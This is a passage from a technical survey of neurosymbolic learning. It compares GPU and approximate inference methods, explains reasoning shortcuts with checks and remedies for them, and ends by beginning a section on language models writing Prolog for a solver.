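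Maene and colleagues' KLay system sorts a circuit's nodes into layers by their height above the inputs. All nodes in a layer perform the same operation, and the layers alternate between multiplication and addition. In the burglar alarm, the bottom layer holds 0.1 for a burglary, 0.9 for no burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake. The next layer multiplies 0.9 by 0.2 to get 0.18 and passes the 0.1 on unchanged. The top layer adds the two to get 0.28. Because of the pass-through nodes, each layer depends only on values from the layer below, so the GPU can compute a whole layer at once. KLay also merges identical parts of different circuits. The 19 circuits for digit addition become one circuit with 19 outputs, so examples with different labels can run in the same batch.

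For the Warcraft circuit, which has about 1.1 million nodes, KLay reduced the time per pass from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds, less than the 2.8 milliseconds the network took on the GPU. Evaluating the nodes one by one on the same GPU had taken 18.9 seconds, longer than on the central processor (CPU), so the GPU helps only after KLay rearranges the circuit. On sums of one-digit numbers, one pass through the training data took 242 seconds in DeepProbLog and 1.3 seconds with KLay.

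KLay starts from a finished circuit, so it reduces neither the time needed to compile the circuit nor the circuit's size. Derkinderen and colleagues use KLay in DeepLog, and their timings for adding two numbers show the two effects separately. The timings are in milliseconds per query and include the neural network but not compilation.

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
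|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | no result | 196 | 54 |

The GPU is 4 to 27 times as fast as the CPU at every size. But going from three digits to four multiplies the GPU's time by 355, so the GPU takes 22 times as long on four digits as the CPU takes on three. The GPU's speedup is therefore too small to handle one more digit in the same time. Marra and colleagues make the general point that acceleration does not remove the combinatorial growth.

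Lobster moves the earlier steps to the GPU as well. It translates a Datalog program into operations on whole tables, such as joining the table of known paths with the table of edges, and the GPU processes the rows in parallel. To fit the tags into fixed blocks of memory, the compiler works out the longest possible proof in advance, and Lobster normally keeps one proof per fact. Biberstein and colleagues report an average speedup of 5.3 times over Scallop on eight applications. On Pathfinder, training time fell only from 41 to 32 hours, presumably because the neural network takes up much of that time.

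Most neurosymbolic systems still run their symbolic part on the CPU. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) counts the time spent moving data between the CPU and GPU as a further disadvantage, but this matters little for small problems. *XLOG*, which keeps its data on the GPU, puts the transfers at about 10% of a training step on digit addition, and its exact inference is slower than that of ProbLog2, which runs on the CPU.

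### Searching only the undecided cases

DPNL, Valentin and colleagues' method, doesn't collect the proofs at all. It gives values to the concepts one at a time and asks a procedure, the oracle, whether the values chosen so far already settle the answer. The oracle returns "always" if every way of filling in the rest gives the answer, "never" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. The whole algorithm is short:

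```
probability(v):
    if oracle(v) = always: return 1
    if oracle(v) = never: return 0
    choose a concept c that has no value in v
    return the sum, over all values y of c, of
        p(c = y) × probability(v with c = y)
```

Suppose two two-digit numbers have the label 63, their sum, and the oracle adds from the right and stops at the first digit that differs from the label. If the last digits are 8 and 4, the sum ends in 2, so the oracle returns "never" and the search skips all 100 combinations of the tens digits. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 90 fail, so the search checks 1,090 cases instead of 10,000. Each further digit multiplies the number of cases by about 10 instead of 100, so the number still grows exponentially. In the experiments, the time per example rose from 0.03 seconds for two digits to 0.48 for three and 6.1 for four.

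Any program that can run on complete values can serve as an oracle. The developer runs it on the partial values and returns "unknown" when it tries to read a missing one. A more sophisticated oracle settles more cases but takes longer per call. To decide whether a path connects two points in a network, the oracle can first assume that every uncertain edge is absent. If a path still exists, the answer is "always". Otherwise, it can assume that every uncertain edge is present, and if there is still no path, the answer is "never". With this kind of oracle, DPNL finished on networks of seven or more points, where ProbLog ran out of time, but ProbLog was faster on networks of up to five.

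The search can also stop early and return bounds. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Each "always" adds the probability of that case to the lower bound, and each "never" subtracts it from the upper bound. For the sum 3 with the digits 0, 1 and 2:

| Case settled | Probability | Result | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 shows 0 | 0.10 | never | 0 to 0.90 |
| Image 1 shows 1, image 2 shows 2 | 0.42 | always | 0.42 to 0.90 |
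| Image 1 shows 1, image 2 shows 0 or 1 | 0.28 | never | 0.42 to 0.62 |

Only the cases in which image 1 shows 2 remain. If the search stops here, the midpoint, 0.52, is within 0.10 of the true probability, which is 0.46. A developer can set either the permitted error or a time limit. The bounds are certain only if we take the network's outputs as correct and assume that the concepts are independent given the input, so they don't protect against a network that confidently misreads an image.

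Loose bounds are often good enough for training. On sums of two four-digit numbers, accuracy stayed close to that of exact inference until the permitted relative error reached about 0.4. A time limit has to exceed a threshold for training to work. On 4×4 visual Sudoku, a limit of 0.06 seconds per example gave 53% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while 0.08 seconds gave 88%. Raising the limit to 0.5 seconds tripled the running time without improving accuracy. The best setting is therefore just above the threshold, which a developer has to find by trial.

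### Training a network to do the inference

A-NeSI, which Emile van Krieken and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the calculation of weighted model counts with a second neural network. For digit addition, this network receives the two lists of digit probabilities and predicts the probability of each sum. To train it, the system generates two random lists of probabilities, draws a digit from each, say 3 and 5, and runs the program to get 8. It then adjusts the network to give 8 a higher probability for those lists. Over many draws, the network's predictions approach the weighted model counts. The training needs no human labels because the program supplies the answers. Afterwards, each query takes a single pass through the network, whatever the number of proofs.

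The learned approximation has no guaranteed error bound, as Valentin and colleagues stress, and is accurate only for probabilities similar to those it was trained on. It also takes time to train.

Valentin and colleagues compared all these methods on adding two numbers, using only CPUs. For numbers of up to four digits, each method made one pass through the training data, with a limit of 24 hours. For eight-digit numbers, the methods were allowed more passes (ten for DPNL) and 48 hours. The table gives the share of new sums that each method answered correctly.

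| | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% | time-out | time-out | time-out |
| Scallop, 3 best proofs | 82.6% | 75.2% | time-out | time-out |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | time-out |
| DPNL, time limit | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| A-NeSI | 89.5% | 77.1% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

Exact DPNL's accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, but its digit network doesn't get worse. An accuracy of 83.2% on four-digit numbers corresponds to about 97.7% per image, the same as for two digits.

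At eight digits, DPNL with a time limit had a standard deviation of 26 points, so some runs failed badly, while A-NeSI's runs differed by only about three points. A-NeSI also needed less than a fiftieth of the reasoning time per example. Its low scores at three and four digits are largely due to the single pass through the data. With 100 passes, its developers reported 96.0% for two digits and 92.6% for four. DPNL is therefore more accurate after little training, and A-NeSI does well with longer training.

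DeepProbLog's time-out at three digits can be consistent with the 132 milliseconds per query in DeepLog's table. The time-out covers a whole training run, while DeepLog's figure leaves out compilation, so most of that run was probably spent collecting proofs and compiling them.

The visual Sudoku task is to decide whether a grid of digit images obeys the rules. For 4×4 grids, exact DPNL reached 91.2% in about 45 minutes of training, and DPNL with a time limit reached 89% in 5 minutes. A-NeSI and NeuPSL both reached about 90%. For 9×9 grids, exact search timed out. DPNL with a time limit reached 75.7% and A-NeSI 72.3%, both starting from a classifier already trained to read digits. Without this pretraining, A-NeSI reached 62% and NeuPSL stayed at 51%, no better than guessing.

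### Compressing the rules into small tables

A program with few inputs can be written out as a table. For the sum of two digits, the table has 10 rows and 10 columns, and the entry in row a and column b is a + b. This entry equals the dot product (a, 1) · (1, b), so 20 vectors of length 2 can replace the 100 entries. *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard matrix method, the truncated singular value decomposition, to find such vectors for any table. The error is small if the table is regular enough.

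For longer sums, the developer splits the program into a tree that adds the digits in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. A sum of 1,024 digits takes ten levels. The table for the last level has 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns, or about 21 million entries, but vectors of length 2 reproduce it almost perfectly with 18,436 numbers.

The system can pass on the expected value of each partial sum instead of the full distribution. In the running example, the expected digits are 1.1 and 1.4, so the expected sum is 2.5. The next level needs probabilities as input, so the system spreads the 2.5 into a bell-shaped curve over the possible sums. This discards information. If the network gives one digit probability 1 of being 0 and the other equal probabilities of being 1 or 7, the sum is either 1 or 7, but the curve peaks at 4. A slower variant avoids the problem by compressing a larger table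 that gives the probability of every sum.

Choi and colleagues trained on 5,000 sums of single digits. The last row shows what a network that reads 99% of digits correctly would achieve.

| | 4 digits | 16 digits | 64 digits | 256 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | 88.9% | 8.4% | time-out | time-out |
| A-NeSI | 93.5% | 17.1% | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| IndeCateR | 92.6% | 83.0% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| CTSketch | 92.2% | 83.8% | 47.1% | 7.8% |
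| 99% accurate reader | 96.1% | 85.1% | 52.6% | 7.6% |

CTSketch's 7.8% accuracy on sums of 256 digits about matches that of a reader with 99% accuracy per digit. Sums suit the method unusually well, since they split into a tree and their tables compress to length 2. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* points out that CTSketch assumes each variable appears in only one part of the program. In Sudoku, every cell appears in 20 constraints, so CTSketch has to treat the constraints as independent and multiply their probabilities.

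The resulting error can be enormous. If all digits are equally probable, two cells differ with probability 8/9. Raising this to the power of 810, the number of pairs that must differ, and multiplying by the 9⁸¹ possible fillings gives an estimate of 7 × 10³⁵ valid grids, about a hundred trillion times too many. The direction of the error depends on how the developer writes the constraints, and some versions in the study gave estimates of almost no valid grids.

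The study's method, APRICOT, combines the constraints before adding up probabilities. It stores each constraint as a tensor train, which assigns a small matrix to every value of every variable. Multiplying the matrices for a full set of values gives approximately 1 if the values obey the constraint and 0 if they don't. Combining two constraints exactly turns matrices of size r into matrices of size r², so combining m constraints would need size rᵐ. APRICOT prevents this growth by compressing the matrices again after combining constraints, which adds a small error each time. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those that assume independence, and it handled problems too large for exact compilation. However, too much compression is risky. Some versions for 9×9 Sudoku estimated the number of valid grids well but couldn't tell valid grids from invalid ones.

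Accurate probabilities do not always matter for learning. On visual Sudoku, the independence shortcut trained digit networks to about 99% accuracy, as well as the better methods did. It was much worse on addition with carries. At each position k, the digits satisfy

A(k) + B(k) + C(k−1) = Y(k) + 10 C(k),

where A and B are the digits of the two numbers, Y is the digit of the sum and C is the carry. If the positions are independent, position 3 can assume that it passes on a carry while position 4 assumes that it receives none. These contradictions weaken the signal from the known sum to the digits, and nearly half of the runs with the shortcut failed. APRICOT keeps the carries consistent and matched exact inference wherever that was possible. The study suspects that such intermediate variables, which no network predicts, explain the difference between the tasks.

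### Choosing a method

1. Estimate the size of the problem by multiplying the numbers of possible values of all concepts. For a program as small as the one for leaves, a developer can store every answer and needs none of the methods above. Two four-digit numbers have 10⁸ combinations, too many to list for every training example.

2. Test whether the task decomposes. Cut the problem into two parts and count how many different messages one part may need to pass to the other. In addition, the message is a carry of 0 or 1, however long the numbers are. In Sudoku, the lower five rows need to know which digits each column has already used, and four filled rows allow up to 126 sets of digits for each of the nine columns. When Derkinderen and colleagues rewrote addition with carries, the time per batch rose only from 5.2 milliseconds for one digit to 6.1 for ten, and the system got 85% of the ten-digit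 sums right. Belief propagation uses the same structure to reach 100 digits. A better encoding therefore achieved far more than a GPU did, but Derkinderen and colleagues caution that such an encoding doesn't exist for every problem.

3. If the problem is small or decomposes, use exact inference, with the circuit on a GPU if training will evaluate it many times. If the program splits into a tree of regular tables, compressed tensors extend this to hundreds of inputs.

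4. If exact inference is too slow, choose according to the purpose. Training can often use a rough signal. A-NeSI is a good choice when the same program has to answer a very large number of queries, and a few best proofs are enough when one chain of facts explains each answer. The independence shortcut is worth trying if the rules connect the network's concepts directly, without intermediate variables such as carries. A system that has to show that a forbidden outcome has a probability below some limit needs guaranteed bounds, and of the approximate methods in Valentin and colleagues' comparison, only DPNL provides them. The same system can use a fast approximation in training and DPNL for the final check.

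## Checking that the learned symbols mean what their names say

Even exact inference is useful only if `pedestrian` is true when there is a pedestrian. Training on final answers doesn't guarantee this. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

The training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". A network can learn a reasoning shortcut, such as classifying pedestrians as red lights, and still get every label right, because the rules for pedestrians and red lights both lead to "stop".

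We can count the shortcuts in this example by listing the four situations an image may show and the symbols a network can assign to each one and still get the label right.

| True situation | Label | Readings that give the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| Red light only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
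| Both | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |

This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to read the four situations, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. All 27 are equally accurate on the training images, and on new images as long as the rules stay the same.

Suppose an ambulance then uses the same network with a different rule, that in an emergency only a pedestrian stops the vehicle. If the network reads pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive at them. Training on both tasks, with a known emergency signal, removes most of the shortcuts. A red light on its own now has to mean "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, so the network can only read it as "red light only". A pedestrian has to stop the vehicle in both cases, with or without a red light, so the network can read either scene as "pedestrian only" or "both". That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 readings. In the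 three wrong ones, the network always recognizes the pedestrian but may miss a red light beside the pedestrian or report one that isn't there, which doesn't change the decision in either task.

Shortcuts do no harm if the rules never change and nobody looks at the concepts. Otherwise, the car's explanation may cite a red light when it stopped for a child. A formal proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true would not show that it stops for real pedestrians.

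### What the labels determine

The same count works for any set of rules. Let g be a true combination of concept values, α(g) the combination that the network reads instead, and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from g. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

If M combinations share a label, they multiply the number of possible readings by M^M. In the driving example, M is 3 for "stop" and 1 for "go". Ten pairs of digits sum to 9, so a network that reads both images together has 10¹⁰ possible readings for that label alone.

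More data of the same kind doesn't help, because training only raises the total probability of the combinations that lead to the label. Moving probability from one of these combinations to another leaves the total unchanged, so the training signal doesn't distinguish between them. Statisticians call such concepts non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them.

The formula depends on the rules, the combinations that occur in the training data, the loss, and the maps the network can learn. Marconato and colleagues explain the first three with a training set of two digit pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. If one network reads each image separately, ten pairs of digits fit the first sum and six fit the second, so the training set has 60 possible readings.

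| Change to the training | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The loss forbids reading two different digits as the same one | 36 |
| The label also states whether the left digit is larger | 15 |
| The label also gives the product | 4 |
| Two more examples: 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

A network that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets both the sum and the product right, because addition and multiplication ignore order. This contradicts Marconato and colleagues, who write that the two labels together leave only the intended reading.

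In the driving example, the network's design can reduce the number of possible readings. Suppose a detector cuts out each object, and the network classifies it as a pedestrian or a red light without seeing the rest of the image. The network then has only 2 × 2 = 4 readings instead of 27. If it also trains on the emergency task, only the intended reading remains.

Two results give conditions under which the concepts are provably learnable. Under the first, any network that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts if the count of shortcuts is zero. The result assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The reasoner must also be less certain when given a mixture of two readings with different answers than when given the clearer reading alone. Probabilistic logic has this property, but whether fuzzy logic does depends on its operators.

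The other result covers limited data, for a network that reads k inputs separately. It requires that repeating a value k times gives a different answer for each value. Digit sums meet this condition, since a + a is different for every a. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 only if they differ, does not, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. When the condition holds, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error. The number of examples that guarantees a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so halving ε takes about four times as many examples for sums of two digits and about a thousand times as many for sums of ten.

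The argument for sums relies on pairs in which a digit appears twice. The benchmark MNIST-Half leaves most of these out and trains only on 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Even a network that reads each image separately can then get every training sum right by reading the digits 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) reports that several systems trained on this benchmark all got 100% of the sums right on test pairs like those in training, but that without concept labels their F1 scores for the digits were between 0.27 and 0.40.

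When a rule acts only as a constraint, a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never predicting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* describes. For example, a network trained mainly on "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" can satisfy the rule on every image by never reporting a pedestrian.

A system that learns its rules can go wrong in even more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts, as when ∂ILP read every digit n as 9 − n. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels can make such a system's concepts accurate without leading to the right rules.

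### Three checks

The first check, done before training, is to count the readings that fit the rules and the planned data. A short program can do this for small tasks like the ones above. For larger tasks, the benchmark suite rsbench, released in 2024, includes a tool called countrss, which writes the condition on α as a logical formula whose solutions are the possible readings and estimates their number with an approximate model counter. The tool assumes that the network processes objects separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

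*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) introduces a method that uses answer set programming to test whether the rules allow exactly one reading. The method suits a developer who only needs to know whether any shortcut exists. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of exchanging values that turn one valid reading into another.

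Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that this symmetry analysis can mislead on realistic data. It assumes that all concepts take their values from one shared set, but in rsbench's scenes of simple objects, colour and material have two values each while shape and size have three. When Xu padded every attribute to three values, symmetries seemed not to explain 90.91% of the pairs of valid readings. When the values of each attribute were exchanged separately instead, symmetries explained every pair. Which values the padded version treated as interchangeable also depended on the order of the attributes in a configuration file.

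Xu also tested whether trained networks make mistakes where the theory predicts them. In 94 of 40,000 test cases of digit arithmetic, the answer was right but the digits were wrong. All 94 were products equal to 0, where the label constrains the digits least because one factor must be 0 but the other can be any digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all such errors occurred in products with 7 as a factor instead. The 94 errors are only 0.2% of the cases, so the networks had learned the digits and occasionally misread one. The experiment confirms where wrong digits can go undetected, but it doesn't show how often networks learn a consistently wrong meaning.

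The second check measures concept accuracy on a small labelled set, which should cover every situation, including rare ones. If a network identifies the concepts correctly in all 60 random images of a situation, its error rate there is below 5% with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Checking the four driving situations this way takes 240 labelled images.

Reporting the accuracy for each value separately is also useful, because the rules can make some values harder to learn. If the label is the larger of two random digits, it is 9 for 19% of pairs but 0 for only 1%. The network therefore gets much less evidence about 0 than about 9, even though both digits are equally common in the images.

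rsbench also measures concept collapse, which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of true combinations and p is the number of combinations that the network ever outputs. A network that reads all three "stop" situations as "red light only" uses two of four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that consistently swaps pedestrians and red lights has a collapse of 0, so a low value doesn't rule out shortcuts. The difference matters for repairs, because a developer can correct a consistent swap afterwards by renaming the symbols, while collapsed concepts have lost the information needed to separate them.

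A developer who has no concept labels can train several networks from different random starting weights and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks all fit the task labels but disagree on the concepts, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that the task has none, since all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

The third check uses the trained network with different rules or on combinations that were missing from training. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that trains on sums of two even or two odd digits and tests on mixed pairs. A method trained without any concept labels read 27% of the digits correctly and got only 5% of the new sums right. On 4×4 Sudoku boards made of digit images, where the test boards resembled the training boards, the same method judged 76% of boards correctly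 as valid or invalid but read only 32% of the digits correctly. Renaming the digits in any of 24 ways keeps every valid board valid, so the valid/invalid labels don't determine which digit is which.

### Remedies and their costs

The next table applies the main remedies to the driving example, which starts with 27 readings.

| Remedy | Cost | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels for all four situations | labels for every combination | 1 |
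| Emergency task | answers for a second task | 4 |
| Separate processing of objects | a reliable detector | 4 |
| Emergency task and separate processing | both of the above | 1 |
| Reconstruction of the input | a second network that redraws the image | 6 |
| Entropy term in the loss | almost none | no guarantee |
| Pretrained concepts | a suitable pretrained model | depends on the model |

Concept labels are the most reliable remedy, but a flexible network may need them for every combination of concepts. If only the images with just a pedestrian or just a red light have concept labels, the network can still label an image with both as pedestrian only, red light only, or both. The number of combinations doubles with each yes/no concept, and the driving images in rsbench have 20 such concepts.

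Separate processing lets labels carry over to new combinations, and it can be enough on its own. Song and Hoehndorf trained a network with one set of outputs for the left digit and another for the right, so it could swap the two. It got 98.5% of the sums right, but its F1 score for the digits was only 0.21. DeepProbLog reads every image with the same digit network, so it can't make this swap. In street scenes, separate processing also introduces the object detector's errors.

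Extra tasks work if they separate the concepts that the original task confuses. The emergency rule does this for pedestrians and red lights, but a second rule that also treats them alike wouldn't help. Adding a constraint to the rules can sometimes have the same effect. For example, a constraint that a traffic light can't be red and green at once stops a network from reading a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. This only works if the training data contain images of pedestrians at green lights, and it can't help with addition, whose rules are already complete.

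Reconstruction requires a second network to be able to redraw the image from the concepts. If the first network gives pedestrians and red lights the same concept, the concepts don't determine which one the second should draw. The first network can still swap concepts consistently, which is why six readings are left in the table. Reconstruction suits digits, but redrawing a whole street from a few yes/no concepts is impractical. Contrastive learning is easier to train and has a similar effect. It trains the network to give two altered versions of the same image the same concepts, and to give different images different concepts.

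An entropy term rewards the network for using all concept values about equally often across a batch of images. This discourages collapse, but no proof exists that it reduces the number of shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues list it, and even concept labels, among the methods that did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a public collection of dashcam images.

Pretrained models may have learned from many captioned images to distinguish common concepts, such as people and traffic lights. Using them requires no new labels, but the model's errors become errors in the concepts. Marconato and colleagues also warn of "symbol hallucinations", in which a prompted model produces wrong symbols that still lead to the right answer. Pretrained models therefore need the same concept check as a network trained from scratch.

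A few labelled examples can do much to give symbols their intended meanings if the network processes objects separately. Galván-López and colleagues used one labelled image per concept and altered copies of it. The network turns each image into a vector, and the average vector of a concept's examples becomes its prototype. The probability of a concept falls with the squared distance to its prototype. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from "pedestrian" and 3 from "red light", the probability of "pedestrian" is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88. The system then takes a stored list of readings that fit the label, weights them by these probabilities and trains the network on the weighted average. This resembles expectation maximization with a limited set of explanations.

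The table compares this method with one that uses no labelled examples and one that combines prototypes with a semantic loss. The digit sums are for pairs of one even and one odd digit.

| | Digits in sums | Sums | Digits in Sudoku | Boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | 27.3% | 5.1% | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| Prototypes and semantic loss | 85.4% | 73.8% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| Prototypes and stored readings | 96.4% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 89.8% |

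The two methods with prototypes perform about equally on Sudoku, but the stored readings cut the training time per pass from 43 to 22 seconds. On the sums, results with the semantic loss had a standard deviation of 17 points for digits and 30 for sums, because some runs learned shortcuts. In a further test on Sudoku, removing the labelled examples lowered the F1 score for the boards from 88.5% to 32.0%, but keeping only one stored reading per board lowered it to 2.7%. This doesn't clearly support Galván-López and colleagues' conclusion that the labelled examples are the most important part of their method.

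Song and Hoehndorf tried to replace labels with general knowledge about the concepts. When a combination breaks a rule of thumb, their system multiplies its probability by a factor below 1 instead of excluding it. On BDD-OIA, they used six concepts and traffic rules written by experts. For digit sums, they used a rule about the order of the two digits.

| | Driving decision | Driving concepts (F1) | Digit sum | Digits (F1) |
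|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer labels only | 76.6% | 0.28 | 98.5% | 0.21 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 76.7% | 0.29 | 99.1% | 0.24 |
| Weighted rules of thumb | 76.8% | 0.36 | 98.8% | 0.50 |
| Full concept labels | 77.0% | 0.46 | 98.9% | 0.99 |

The driving decisions were almost equally accurate in every row, so they did not reveal the differences between the concepts. The concept score stayed below 0.5 even with full labels, so most of the remaining driving errors come from misrecognizing things in the images, not from shortcuts. The large gain on digits depends on the order rule, which holds only because the researchers built it into the data. Without it, the F1 score dropped to 0.26. When they deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the system moved towards that shortcut.

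The best remedy therefore depends on which concepts a later task will need. For an ambulance, it is worth collecting labels to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, but perhaps not to distinguish two kinds of obstacle for which the vehicle always stops.

### Can independent predictions show uncertainty?

If some shortcuts remain, the system should at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. A car that can't tell whether it sees a pedestrian or a red light can still stop and report that it isn't sure which it sees. Most neurosymbolic systems don't express this uncertainty. Their networks predict each concept independently given the image, and researchers disagree about whether that is why.

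*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) started the dispute by proving that the independence assumption biases these systems towards solutions without uncertainty. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem with the XOR task. The network sees two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and the label is true if the digits differ. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves every label correct, so the data can't distinguish the swapped reading from the intended one.

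Given images of a 1 and a 0, a suitably uncertain system would give the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. Independent predictions can't express this. If they give each image a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, all four pairs have probability 0.25. Two of those pairs have equal digits, so the probability of the correct label falls from 1 to 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards one reading or the other. In the experiment, all 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them swapped the two digits.

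van Krieken and colleagues then gave the network one output for each of the four pairs. They also changed the loss so that it rewarded equal probabilities for all pairs that fit the label. This network predicted the labels correctly and gave each of the two possible pairs a probability of 0.5. The new loss was necessary, since more expressive networks also tend towards certainty with the usual one. With independent outputs, the same loss taught the network nothing. A drawback of this design is that the number of outputs doubles with every yes/no concept.

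In 2025, Faronius and Dos Martires objected that the 2024 analysis studied an atypical setting. van Krieken and colleagues replied that the problem used to support this objection contains no shortcuts, so it can't show whether a system handles them. Marra and colleagues' point that independence is a modelling choice supports a stronger version of the objection. They note that even DeepProbLog, which starts from independent random choices, can create dependence through shared causes in its rules.

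For the XOR task, one additional fact is enough:

```
0.5::swapped.
bit(X, B) :- raw(X, B), not swapped.
bit(X, B) :- raw(X, A), swapped, B is 1 - A.
```

Here `raw` is the neural predicate. If it reads the images as 1 and 0 with certainty, the program gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each, and the label "different" still has probability 1. van Krieken and colleagues accept that additional facts can express any dependence, but say that people normally run these systems with a fixed program that has no such facts. The limitation therefore applies to systems that use independent predictions without changing the program. Adding the fact also requires the programmer to know about the shortcut in advance, which is possible for two bits but much harder for 20 driving concepts.

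Other methods find the alternative readings during training. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the term "confusion set" for the readings that the data can't tell apart, and states the goal as giving them all equal probability. BEARS, a 2024 method, approaches this goal with an ensemble, usually of five to ten networks. Each network makes independent predictions, but an extra term in the loss encourages the networks to learn different concepts. One may read a pedestrian as a red light while another reads it correctly. Averaging their predictions then gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of about 0.5 each, while a concept that all networks read the same way, such as a green light, stays certain.

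The system has to average the networks' probabilities for whole situations. In this example, half the probability goes to "pedestrian only" and half to "red light only", so the car stops with probability 1. Averaging each concept separately and treating the results as independent would give a stopping probability of only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Song and Hoehndorf found that on BDD-OIA, an ensemble of three networks reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual accuracy, from 0.33 to 0.18. The F1 score for the concepts rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. On MNIST-Half, the calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.12 and the F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.30. Users can therefore use an ensemble to identify which concepts to distrust, but not to correct them.

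Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2025, need only one network. They build up the concepts in steps:

1. All concepts start out masked, which means that their values are unknown.
2. The network looks at the image and at the values revealed so far, and predicts the masked concepts.
3. The system reveals some of these values, and the last two steps repeat until no concept is masked.

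In the XOR task, the model can reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then give the second digit the opposite value with certainty. This produces (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal probability, and no other pairs, which independent predictions can't do. Predictions within a single step are still independent, so the system can reuse existing inference methods that rely on independence. The loss has one part for recovering masked concepts, one for recovering masked labels and one that encourages varied concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that these models match or beat BEARS on calibration and on concept accuracy for unfamiliar combinations.

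Uncertainty can also reduce the number of concept labels needed, because people can label the most ambiguous concepts first. With BEARS, this took fewer labels than choosing what to label by an ordinary network's uncertainty. In the driving example, people would label images with a pedestrian or a red light and skip images of empty roads, which have the same interpretation in all 27 readings.

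## Language models that write facts and rules for a solver

In the hybrids described so far, a person or a search procedure supplies the rules, and a network fills in the probabilities of a fixed list of atoms. A language model can instead write the whole program. It reads a problem in ordinary language and produces facts, rules and a query, which Prolog or another solver runs. Researchers call this autoformalization. People translated text into logic by hand long before language models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a 1986 project that encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, using rules and negation as failure.

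### Translating and repairing a puzzle

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, show their models a solved puzzle about three houses in a row. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in them. Each eats a different lunch (spaghetti, pizza or grilled cheese) and likes a different colour (red, yellow or white). There are five clues:

1. The people who like red and yellow are neighbours.
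2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow.
3. The pizza eater lives beside the person who likes red.
4. Peter's house is immediately to the left of the spaghetti eater's.
5. Eric eats spaghetti.

A compact Prolog version looks like this:

```
solve(S) :-
    S = [house(1,_,_,_), house(2,_,_,_), house(3,_,_,_)],
    member(house(_,arnold,_,_), S),
    member(house(_,_,cheese,_), S),
    member(house(_,_,_,white), S),
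    member(house(R,_,_,red), S),
    member(house(Y,_,_,yellow), S), abs(R - Y) =:= 1,   % clue 1
    member(house(Y,_,spaghetti,_), S),                  % clue 2
    member(house(P,_,pizza,_), S), abs(P - R) =:= 1,    % clue 3
    member(house(L,peter,_,_), S), Y =:= L + 1,         % clue 4
    member(house(Y,eric,_,_), S).                       % clue 5
```

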